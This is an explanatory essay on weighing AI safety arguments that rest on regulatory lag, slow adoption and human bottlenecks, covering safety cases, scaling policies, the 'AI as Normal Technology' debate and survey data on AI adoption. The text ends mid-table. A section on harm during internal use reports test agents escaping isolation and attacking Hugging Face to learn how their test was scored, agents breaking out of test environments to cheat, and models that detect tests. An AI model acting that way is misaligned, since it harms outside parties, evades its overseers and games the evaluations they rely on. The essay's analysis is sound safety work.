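# Judging AI safety arguments that rest on institutional friction

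## What it means to rest a safety argument on delay

An AI safety argument gives reasons for thinking that an AI system will not cause some serious harm. Most such arguments concern what the system can do, what its developer has trained it to refuse, and which filters and monitors surround it. Others concern the world the system enters, where regulators take years to approve a product, firms change their working habits slowly, and much work still needs a person to do it or approve it. People who argue from these facts hold that even a dangerous capability will take a long time to do damage, because the steps in between are slow.

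Friction here means anything in institutions or human work that slows the path from an AI capability to its effects without changing the AI itself. For example, the six weeks that a chemical supplier spends checking a new customer are friction. A filter that blocks requests for explosives recipes is a safeguard instead, because it is part of the system the developer ships.

Institutional friction comes in three main kinds. Regulatory lag is the time public authorities take to approve a use of a technology or write rules for it. For example, US law bars a manufacturer from selling a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has judged it safe and effective. Adoption delay is the time between a capability becoming available and organisations using it widely and deeply. A hospital can buy software that drafts discharge letters, but its doctors may still dictate their letters three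 years later because nobody has settled who is responsible for mistakes. A human bottleneck is a step that only people can do, or that people are required to do, and that limits the speed of the whole process. Software can draft the deed for a house in minutes, but where the law requires a notary to witness the signature, the sale has to wait until a notary is available.

### Two opposite meanings of regulatory lag

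Regulatory delay can help or harm safety, depending on what the regulator is slow to do. *Regulating on the Technological Margin* (2017), from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, recounts a distinction that the legal writer Peter Huber drew in 1983 between "gatekeepers" and "exorcists". Gatekeepers admit new products to the market only if they look beneficial, so a delay keeps a product out. Exorcists search for unacceptable risks and try to reduce or remove them, so a delay leaves a risky product already in use.

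Delivery drones need approval from the US Federal Aviation Administration. In the interview *when innovation breaks rules*, Adam Thierer, a critic of prior approval, complains that the agency has delayed them for many years. He distinguishes technologies that are "born free" from those born into regulatory captivity. General-purpose chatbots are in the first group. OpenAI put ChatGPT on the web in 2022 without first asking any authority for permission.

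For technologies of that sort, slow government means slow rule-writing, as the European Union's AI Act illustrates. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, the final text appeared in July 2024, amendments followed in 2026, and the Act will take full effect in 2028, seven years after it was proposed. Until a duty comes into force, it holds no product back. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act requires too much of companies but also criticizes the 2026 amendments, saying that with them Brussels "only bought (itself) more time".

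A safety argument that relies on slow regulators has to name the regulator and the decision that would be delayed. A company needs approval to sell diagnostic software as a medical device, so a slow review can delay harm from that software. It doesn't delay harm from a general chatbot's answer to someone who describes a rash, because that exchange needs no such approval.

### Safety cases, and where friction gets into them

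Arguments from friction appear in newspaper columns and parliamentary hearings, but they can be examined most closely in safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The regulator set goals, and the operator had to show how the plant met them. The offshore oil and rail industries adopted the practice after accidents of their own. Researchers have recently applied it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) keeps the traditional burden of proof, under which reviewers presume the system unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it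 is not.

A safety case has four parts. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something, such as that a model cannot perform a certain harmful task. The evidence is test results, field data and other material that establishes facts. The argument is the reasoning that gets from the evidence to the claim. The operating setting, which Buhl and colleagues call the scope, covers who can use the system, in what way, with which safeguards running, and for how long.

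Buhl and colleagues sketch an example that shows how much the setting can include. Anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. The developer aims to show that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The scope allows for one year of expected improvement in the prompts and supporting software that people build around the model. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

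What could support a claim like that? Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, give the grounds that most later work has adopted:

- The model is unable to do the harm ("inability").
- Its developer contains it, so that it could not do the harm even if it or its users tried ("control").
- It can do the harm but reliably will not ("trustworthiness").

Clymer and colleagues add a fourth kind of argument for much more powerful systems, which is deference to the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) still reports consensus on a hierarchy of inability, control and alignment, where alignment is roughly what Clymer and colleagues mean by trustworthiness.

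In rough outline, an inability argument starts with a red team, a group that plays the attacker, listing ways that people or the model itself could cause the harm. The red team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out those plans. The developer trains the model further on these tasks to make sure that failure reflects a real limit rather than reluctance or poor prompting. If the model still fails, and will keep failing for as long as the safety case applies, the developer concludes that it cannot do the harm.

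None of these grounds mentions a slow agency or a shortage of skilled technicians. Such friction usually enters the argument through assumptions about the setting, which often go unwritten. Clymer and colleagues describe inability as having no power to cause a catastrophe "in any realistic setting", so somebody has to decide which settings are realistic. If the red team drops a plan because it would need a trained virologist, the safety case then depends on virologists being scarce, even if all the written evidence is about the model's test scores.

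In a published definition, Google DeepMind describes one dangerous capability as significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biological threats. Habli and colleagues point out that for harm to follow, the non-expert must also have hostile intent and access to the necessary resources. Both are facts about society, although the definition reads like a property of a model.

Safety cases can still include friction. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that safety belongs only to the whole arrangement of people, organisations and machines, and that claims about a component without a context of use are "merely technical artifice". On that view, a safety case that left out its surroundings would be worse than one that relied on them. The harm comes from leaving the assumption unstated. If the developer writes "this case assumes that fewer than a few hundred people have the relevant skill",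 a reviewer can ask for the evidence and set a date to look again. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds and withdraw approval when it does not. Nobody can check an unstated assumption in this way. The risk is greater because AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan complain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and a delay that exists at release may be gone a year later.

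### Scaling policies

A safety case concerns one system, while a scaling policy covers a whole company. The policy is a developer's published rules on which safeguards it must have before building or releasing more capable models. Its core is a set of capability thresholds, each tied to a commitment to add certain protections, or hold the model back, if tests show that the model can do a certain dangerous thing. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, counts 11 companies that have since adopted similar frameworks and notes that laws in California, New York and the EU have built on them. A threshold can itself depend on friction. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) places one where a model could substitute for the "scarce human expertise" that is currently the main barrier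 to novel chemical and biological weapons. Meeting the policy's terms does not establish that a system is safe. Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must also justify the thresholds, by explaining why a model below them poses no unacceptable risk.

### Technical guarantees and what developers have in their place

A technical guarantee is firmer than an argument that rests on delay. It shows from the properties of the system and its safeguards that a stated harm cannot occur under stated conditions. Engineers in other fields can sometimes provide one. For example, a railway engineer can prove that the signalling logic never gives two trains a green light onto the same stretch of track at the same time, provided that the equipment works as specified.

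Today's AI models have few guarantees of this kind. Lee and colleagues explain that this is because the engineer's proof starts from a specification, and nobody writes a full specification for a large AI model. Developers train it on vast amounts of data towards a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and find out afterwards what it can do. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) concludes that formal safety verification of AI agents, systems that take actions on their own, is "practically impossible". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, makes the milder claim that verification tools exist but rely on assumptions and rarely match ordinary methods in performance.

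Most technical evidence about AI safety consists of test results, which have known weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. A red team that finds no problem may have had too little time or access. Models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go undetected. Safeguards have improved, though users can still sometimes get a harmful answer by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Anthropic expects its protections against weapons misuse to hold but adds that it "cannot make guarantees" against attackers who keep adapting.

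Friction and test scores should be compared as two kinds of imperfect evidence. A critic cannot dismiss an argument from friction merely because friction is not conclusive proof, since test scores are not conclusive either. However weak the tests are, though, the argument still depends on how long the delay actually is.

Tests and friction fail in different ways. Tests examine something the developer has and can examine again whenever the model changes. Friction depends on laboratories, agencies and customers, and the developer may be the last to learn that it has disappeared. But a model that recognises a test can make the result unreliable, while a supplier's six-week background check takes six weeks regardless of what the model has noticed. These differences are a reason to want both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends layers of independent defences, including controls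 on laboratory materials, so that one can hold when another fails. The benefit depends on the layers being independent, and they are not if the same advance in AI both defeats the safeguard and shortens the delay.

### Timing claims and safety claims

People can draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence of delay if they mistake a timing claim for a safety claim. A timing claim is that a harm will not occur before some date, whereas a safety claim is that something prevents the harm, or makes it acceptably unlikely, for as long as people use the system.

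Suppose a company releases the weights of a model that can guide a saboteur through disabling a common type of controller in water treatment plants. Anyone can download and run the model, but saboteurs will need about a year to work out which plants use the controller and how to reach it. The timing claim "No attack of this kind will happen in the next six months" is then true, but the safety claim "Releasing this model does not create an unacceptable risk to water supplies" is false, because saboteurs could attack after that year and the company cannot recall the files. The six months may still be useful because they give water companies time to replace the controllers, but the supply becomes safe only if the companies do so.

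Safety claims can be hard to distinguish from timing claims in safety cases, because many cases cover a fixed period. Clymer and colleagues define a deployment window, the time during which the system operates, and require a fresh assessment before anyone extends it. A case that covers one year can still be a proper safety claim if the developer can switch the system off at the end of the year and doing so stops the harm. If the harm is already under way by then, or the weights are already on other people's computers, the delay has only postponed the damage until after the period the case covers.

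### Three sample arguments

Three short arguments show how differently people can lean on friction.

- Argument A: "People still direct AI research, so the risk from automated research is low."
- Argument B: "A novice with a chatbot still lacks laboratory skill."
- Argument C: "Adoption takes decades, so new rules can wait."

Argument A relies on a human bottleneck and appears mostly in scaling policies. It is meant to address the worry that AI systems could take over the work of AI researchers and speed up progress so much that other dangers, such as help with weapons, arrive in quick succession. Companies try to test for this, but the results are becoming less clear. As early as February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research was becoming increasingly difficult and required judgements "more subjective than we would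 like". Argument A is most attractive when test results are unclear, because anyone can see whether people still choose the experiments. But the conclusion about risk depends on whether their choosing still limits the speed of the work, which is harder to see.

Argument B also relies on a human bottleneck, the practical skill of handling living material, and it belongs most naturally in a safety case. It states no conclusion, but the speaker usually means that the model is therefore safe to release. That is a safety claim, and the word "still" supports at most a claim about timing. The technical evidence on whether the bottleneck holds is unsettled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. The report also states that it is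 difficult to assess how much material barriers still hold back people who want these weapons.

Argument C relies on adoption delay and belongs to public policy. It draws on the view that AI is a "normal technology", which will spread through the economy at the pace of earlier ones. There is a respectable case for waiting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The AI Act illustrates both risks. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, so the European Parliament and the Council of member states had to add one. But a law that needs seven years to take full effect also has to be started well before anyone is sure it is needed.

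## Finding the route to harm and checking that the delay lies on it

Slow adoption may not delay a given harm, because the harm may happen without any organisation adopting anything. A reviewer therefore starts by writing out the steps from the trained model to the people who would be hurt, and marks the ones that the friction slows.

For a new AI model, the route can include five steps.

| Step | What happens | Friction that may slow it |
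|---|---|---|
| Use inside the developer | Staff test the model and put it to work on the company's own research | Little, since the developer usually needs no customer and no outside approval |
| Release | The developer opens the model to users, or publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | Approval, for uses where the law requires it |
| Copying or theft | Somebody outside the company gets their own copy of the weights | The time it takes to find the computers and skills to run the copy |
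| Adoption by organisations | Hospitals, firms and agencies build the model into their daily work | Purchasing, retraining, unsettled liability, sector regulators |
| Harm at scale | Many people suffer the effects | Depends on the harm: for example, scarce materials or skilled helpers |

Few harms pass through all five steps. Suppose a model tends to recommend the wrong drug doses. If the worry is that hospitals will build it into their prescribing software, the route to harm runs through adoption, and slow purchasing committees delay the harm. But a gang that uses the same model to break into hospital computers only needs access to it. That route goes straight from release to harm, so the hospitals' caution about buying AI does not slow the gang.

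A simple test is to imagine that the friction lasts forever. If no hospital ever bought an AI product, the prescribing software would never give a wrong dose, but the break-ins would still happen. So slow purchasing lies on the first route but not the second. The test also reveals bypasses, which are routes to the same harm that avoid the friction. For instance, patients can ask a chatbot about their doses at home without waiting for a hospital to buy anything.

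### The case that AI will spread slowly

The fullest argument for slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will change society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. The word does not mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They present their forecast as the median outcome rather than a certainty, and they leave out military AI.

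Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to social effect into four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads, and it may require firms, norms and laws to change. In an example from a reviewer of their work on the legal site Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion means convincing law firms to take up the tool in large numbers.

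Each stage has its own limits on speed. In invention, the number of AI papers doubles in under two years, but researchers crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. Hardware and computing costs also slow new methods. But Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if progress in methods sped up without limit.

Innovation is slow where mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. This took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last. Many organisations also rely on unwritten knowledge, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each sector, and sometimes in each firm.

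Adoption takes time even when a product is free and reaches everyone overnight, because people have to change their habits and learn where the product goes wrong. In high-stakes work, they have good reason to be careful. The health-records company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the test data partly contained the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

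"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main example of slow diffusion. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central generating station, its productivity gains had still not appeared in the statistics. Factory owners got little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which also meant hiring, training and managing people differently.

The estimate of decades comes from the way innovation and diffusion depend on each other. Firms try a product, developers learn from its failures and change it, and firms then reorganise around the new version. This loop ran for several decades with electricity, computers and the internet, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI.

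This becomes an argument about safety only with the further premise that benefits and risks alike come mainly "from AI deployment rather than from development". If a harm does come mainly from deployment, slow deployment delays that harm too. A reviewer has to check the premise separately for each harm, because evidence about factories and sepsis tools cannot establish it.

### Jobs and misuse rest on different arguments

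Narayanan and Kapoor drew a similar line themselves a year later, in an exchange with the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) called their essay one of the best and wisest pieces of writing about AI. He noted that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. But he also asked what would happen if their thesis was wrong and AI systems began to improve themselves.

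In their reply of May 2026, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say Thompson agrees with them about jobs but is far more worried about AI-assisted hacking and biological weapons. They answer that they made two separate arguments. The one about jobs depends on slow diffusion, because a firm has to buy or build a product, reorganise its work and deal with regulation before the product can replace anyone. The one about misuse depends on the balance of offence and defence, meaning whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They add that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

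In a safety case, *AI as Normal Technology* can support the claim that AI will not replace most accountants within five years, but not the claim that AI-assisted fraud is equally far off. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that slow adoption does not hold attackers back.

Kapoor and Narayanan's case about misuse therefore has to rest on other evidence, and they offer some from computer security. Programs that automatically search software for flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. They argue that defenders came out ahead partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than outsiders do. They also admit that earlier transitions did harm. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They don't expect the transition to AI to go smoothly by default either, and they want governments to invest in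 resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

### Critics of the thesis

The AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to advance very quickly, disputes the premise that careful institutions set the pace of AI adoption. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most conservative users, while the most aggressive ones will decide how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may still lack a good sepsis tool, but many doctors already type treatment plans into a chatbot and ask whether it sees a problem. The software was easy enough to use that they started doing this without any committee's approval.

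They also say that AI companies, governments and armed forces are the users who matter most for their own forecast. They say worries about slow diffusion "lose most of their force" inside an AI company, where the staff are skilled, regulation is light, and little stops them from using the newest model. If the danger begins with AI speeding up AI research, it begins in the sector where adoption is fastest.

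*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) raises a different objection. Its author grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about diffusion, but argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting. The author also doubts that electricity is the right precedent, since earlier technologies helped people think and act, while AI can do some of the thinking itself. If AI belongs in a new category, four decades of slow electrification is weak evidence about it.

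Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had responded to the first group of critics in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They point out that deployment is not the same as diffusion, and that a figure for how many doctors use AI may include those who only use it to transcribe dictated notes. They also argue that a model which improved its own design would still face external bottlenecks, such as regulation and the need for real-world experiments. They concede in a note that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems achieve self-improvement.

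The *guide* separates the economic case from the safety case, much as the later reply to Thompson does. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the two are "largely different", so a reader can accept one and reject the other. Their safety case is mainly that people can keep AI under control without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals.

That answers the critics who treat the whole thesis as a claim about speed, but part of the 2025 essay's case against catastrophic misalignment, where an AI system acts against its developer's intentions, does rely on adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system would have to prove itself in less critical work long before anybody let it make consequential decisions. They imagine a robot that ignores traffic laws because it was told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it. The argument treats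 adoption as a series of tests, and it works only if a system can do no serious damage before passing them.

### Harm during internal use

In July 2026 a system did damage before anyone outside its developer had adopted it. OpenAI was testing several models on hacking problems, using large numbers of AI agents that it had meant to keep apart from one another. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

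The attack began on 11 July, three days after the agents started exchanging messages. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It was 20 July before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

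OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the model that did most to drive the attack as a research prototype "not intended for release". No customer had bought it and no organisation had redesigned its work around it. The route had two steps, use inside the developer and harm to an outsider, and none of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe for adoption and diffusion lies on it. The models also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products, as Forlini notes, so evidence about those safeguards would not have covered this route either.

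METR's counts are approximate. Its investigators analysed about 1,300 agent transcripts, largely with AI tools they describe as often unreliable, and a small part of the agents' activity was missing from the data. They mostly looked at the week from 7 to 13 July and did not examine OpenAI's response. None of this casts doubt on the route, which OpenAI accepts.

There have been other such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that Anthropic had described similar cases, in which agents escaped from their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) lists further cases at OpenAI, including one in which agents attacked a software repository and tried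 to upload malicious software. The cases vary in seriousness and can't be used to estimate what share of all AI risk arises inside developers, but they show that the share is above zero.

A safety case that begins on the day of release would leave out harm that reaches outsiders while the developer's own staff are testing and using the model. Feakins, Habli and Morgan's complaint that AI safety cases concentrate on release therefore matters for safety as well as for record-keeping. A developer that relies on slow adoption must show separately what protects outsiders during this internal testing and use.

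### Attackers who adopt faster than defenders

Attackers can also avoid the delay from slow adoption by adopting AI quickly themselves. A gang of five can change its methods in an afternoon, whereas a hospital has to find the money, check the supplier and train its staff. Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended now and will be at real risk.

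Friction can make the danger worse when it slows defenders more than attackers. Suppose that AI tools become good at finding flaws in the appointment software used by a thousand clinics. A gang starts to use the tools after one month, and the clinics start after twelve. For eleven months, the gang can find flaws that the clinics cannot. If the clinics took two years instead, the gap would grow to twenty-three months. It would therefore be a mistake to cite slow adoption by clinics as a reason for calm.

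The clinics may not all need to adopt the tools, because the software's maker could use them to find and fix the flaws, then send everybody an update. Narayanan and Kapoor give a real example, in which Google added language models to its tools for testing open-source software and so found problems that older methods had missed. This reply is good where one capable company maintains the software and customers install updates promptly. It is weaker where a power station runs an old control system whose maker has gone out of business. A reviewer should therefore ask who would make the repair and how long it would take to reach the last user.

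Rules can slow the defender too. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026), Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models to defend itself in July and had to turn to Chinese models. The Trump administration had forced the US companies to limit their models' cybersecurity capabilities as a condition of release. The restriction held back the victim, while the attacking agents worked inside OpenAI without the usual safeguards. Anyone who counts such a restriction as friction in favour of safety also has to account for how much it hinders the defence.

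### Openly downloadable models

Some friction depends on a company controlling who uses its model. For example, a developer might spend six weeks checking the identity and purpose of each customer who wants help with security testing. If the people this check is meant to stop can download a model of similar ability and run it on their own computers, they no longer apply, and the six-week check doesn't delay them.

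How long such a check remains useful depends on how far downloadable models lag behind the best closed ones. Kapoor and Narayanan put that lag at no more than a few months. They conclude that restricting access can gain only that much time, and that a technical advance making training cheaper could end the arrangement suddenly. Someone who steals a closed model also avoids the check, even if the developer never releases it.

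Open models remove only some delays. To carry out a biological attack, a person with a downloaded model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which are barriers later on the route. So a reviewer should identify which steps an open model lets people skip. Users no longer have to wait for the developer's permission, and the developer can't withdraw access later, but a supplier of laboratory materials can still check its customers.

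Defenders can download the same models. Platformer reports that after the Hugging Face attack, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to share open security tools, though Platformer regards the alliance mostly as a lobbying effort. Whether open models raise or lower the overall risk therefore depends on the particular harm. Either way, a developer's access checks usually hold people back only until a comparable model is available for download.

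### Calculating how much risk the delay covers

Once the reviewer has drawn the routes, simple arithmetic shows how much a delay can achieve. Suppose a team estimates the risk of a certain harm over the next two years and judges that 60% of it runs through adoption by organisations and 40% through bypasses. The team also finds that slow adoption will cut the risk on the adoption route by 90%.

The delay cuts the risk on the adoption route from 60% of the original total to 6%, but leaves the 40% on the bypasses unchanged. That leaves 46% of the original risk, so a delay that looked 90% effective has removed only 54%. About 87% of the remaining risk (40 out of 46) lies on the bypasses.

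If *s* is the share of risk on the slowed route and *c* is the proportion by which the delay cuts the risk on that route, the fraction of the original risk that remains is 1 − *s* × *c*. The share of the remaining risk that lies on bypasses is (1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *s* × *c*). The table gives some other cases.

| Share of risk on the slowed route | Cut on that route | Original risk remaining | Part of the remainder on bypasses |
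|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 73% | 96% |
| 60% | 90% | 46% | 87% |
| 60% | 99% | 41% | 99% |
| 80% | 90% | 28% | 71% |
| 95% | 90% | 14.5% | 34% |

Improving an already effective delay does little if much of the risk bypasses it. If 60% of the risk is on the slowed route, raising the cut on that route from 90% to 99% removes only about another five percentage points of the total risk, whereas halving the risk on the bypasses would remove twenty. The delay also can't reduce the total risk by more than the share on the slowed route. If a developer needs a 90% reduction and the delay covers only 60% of the risk, no evidence about the length of the delay will be enough.

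The shares are guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of putting probabilities on AI risk, since forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude and there is no good record of similar events to check them against. The calculation needs only relative shares, which are somewhat easier to argue about, but a sensible team would still give a range. If its members cannot agree on whether the slowed route carries 30% or 80% of the risk, then between 28% and 73% remains, and the safety case has to be acceptable with 73% remaining. The AI Futures Project warns that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to act as if one were sure of safety.

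The calculation also assumes that the routes do not affect one another, but they often do. People who find one route blocked may try another. In the example, the delay holds back 54% of the original risk (90% of 60%). If a third of that moves to the bypasses and causes harm there just as readily, the remaining risk rises by 18 points, from 46% to 64%. Slow adoption by defenders would also increase the risk from the bypasses. If it made them a quarter more dangerous, that risk would rise from 40% to 50% of the original total, and the remaining risk would be 56% even if no attacker changed course.

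## Measuring adoption and regulatory delays and how fast they shrink

A delay in the steps leading to harm can support a safety argument only if someone can say how long it lasts. The measured length depends heavily on which events mark the start and end of the delay, as the history of electric power shows.

In his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David used the slow adoption of electricity to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet around 1900, only 3% of homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to the newsletter Faster, Please!. Owners had stacked their factories around a single huge steam engine, as History News Network explains, and gained little from electric motors until they redesigned the factories.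 Productivity growth in US manufacturing picked up markedly only after the First World War.

Counting from 1881, electricity reached its first customers almost immediately, but it took more than 19 years to supply a twentieth of factory power, and productivity growth sped up only after nearly 40 years. An argument about house fires from bad wiring would need the shortest of these delays, because the first customers could already have a fire, while an argument about jobs lost to redesigned factories could use a much longer one.

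### Choosing the start, the end and the unit

The measured delay also depends on the starting date. Suppose a developer's model can read chest X-rays reliably in January 2027, the product goes on sale in July 2027, and a tenth of hospitals use it by July 2029. The delay is 30 months if measured from when the model had the capability, but only 24 months if measured from when the product went on sale. A safety case that starts when the product goes on sale can include only those 24 months.

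Measuring only the firms that have already adopted also understates the typical delay. If 25 out of 100 clinics took up a tool after 18 months on average, and the other 75 still don't have it after four years, "18 months" describes only the fastest quarter. For the typical clinic, we know only that the delay exceeds four years.

Averages also don't show how soon the fastest users start. If one clinic in twenty starts within a month, a harm that a single careless clinic can cause may be only a month away, however slow the others are. It is therefore better to report a range from the earliest adopters to the typical user, and to use whichever end fits the harm.

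The number of users and how extensively they use AI also need separate measurements. A law firm where one trainee tidies an email with a chatbot counts as a user, and so does a firm that drafts all its contracts with AI.

### How many firms use AI

The main official record of AI adoption in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The Bureau divides a sample of 1.2 million businesses into groups and surveys each group every 12 weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that about 20,000 businesses answered each round in late 2025.

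*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of businesses said they used AI in "producing goods or services" in September 2023, and about 10% did in late 2025. The figure then jumped to about 18% because the Bureau changed the question to ask about AI use in "any of its business functions". On this broader question, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Bureau data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

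The Bureau changed the wording again that month and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The programmer Simon Willison traces the change to an executive order in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The latest result is 25.0%, for the two weeks ending 1 November 2026.

Drawing a single line from 3.7% to 25% would therefore be a mistake. Short-run movements can also mislead. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the same survey that appeared to show adoption falling among large companies, about 12% of which then said yes. On the broader question, the share of companies with at least 250 employees saying yes rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, by Willison's calculation. A safety case that relied on the apparent slowdown would have been out of date within months.

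Surveys taken at the same time can differ even more. Allen compares three from the end of 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI. The Real-Time Population Survey, a survey of individuals, found that 41% of workers used generative AI for work. The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, a survey of executives, found that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI in some form.

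Firm size explains part of the gap. About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up under 1% of firms but employ 56% of workers, and they are the heaviest users of AI. The adoption rate is therefore higher when firms are weighted by number of employees than when each firm counts once.

Allen thinks these differences in sampling and weighting probably account for much of the gap, but they can't account for all of it. A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weights the Bureau's own answers by employment, and the result rises only from 18% to 32%. That still leaves 46 percentage points between the Census and Atlanta Fed figures. Allen suggests that executives may know more about what their firms do, or may feel pressure to say they use AI, but doesn't settle which matters more.

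Official European figures are also lower than the executives' answers. In 2025, 20% of EU businesses with at least 10 employees used AI, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). Payment records give a much higher US figure. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026.

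### How much work people do with it

Workers use generative AI far less intensively than any of these shares suggest. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed US adults had used it for work in the past week, but workers used it during only 6.3% of all working hours, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* By workers' own estimates, it saved an average of 2.2% of hours across all workers, including those who never use it, or about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week.

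All three figures have risen since 2024, when 28.2% of workers used AI weekly and AI assisted 4.1% of work hours. The growth came mainly from more people using AI, while the typical user's use grew only slightly. AI assisted about 14.5% of a weekly user's hours in 2024 and about 16% in 2026, based on dividing the assisted share of hours by the share of workers who use AI weekly.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69% actively used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow". People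 use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it.

In slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan used an earlier estimate of the share of working hours spent using generative AI to argue that adoption happens at human speed. He contrasted that share, 0.5% to 3.5%, with the 40% of US adults who used the technology. The newest estimate of that share is well above his range, but part of the difference comes from the method of measurement, since the Real-Time Population Survey already put the share at 4.1% in 2024.

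Each measure leaves something out that could matter to a safety argument.

| Measure | Latest US result | What it leaves out |
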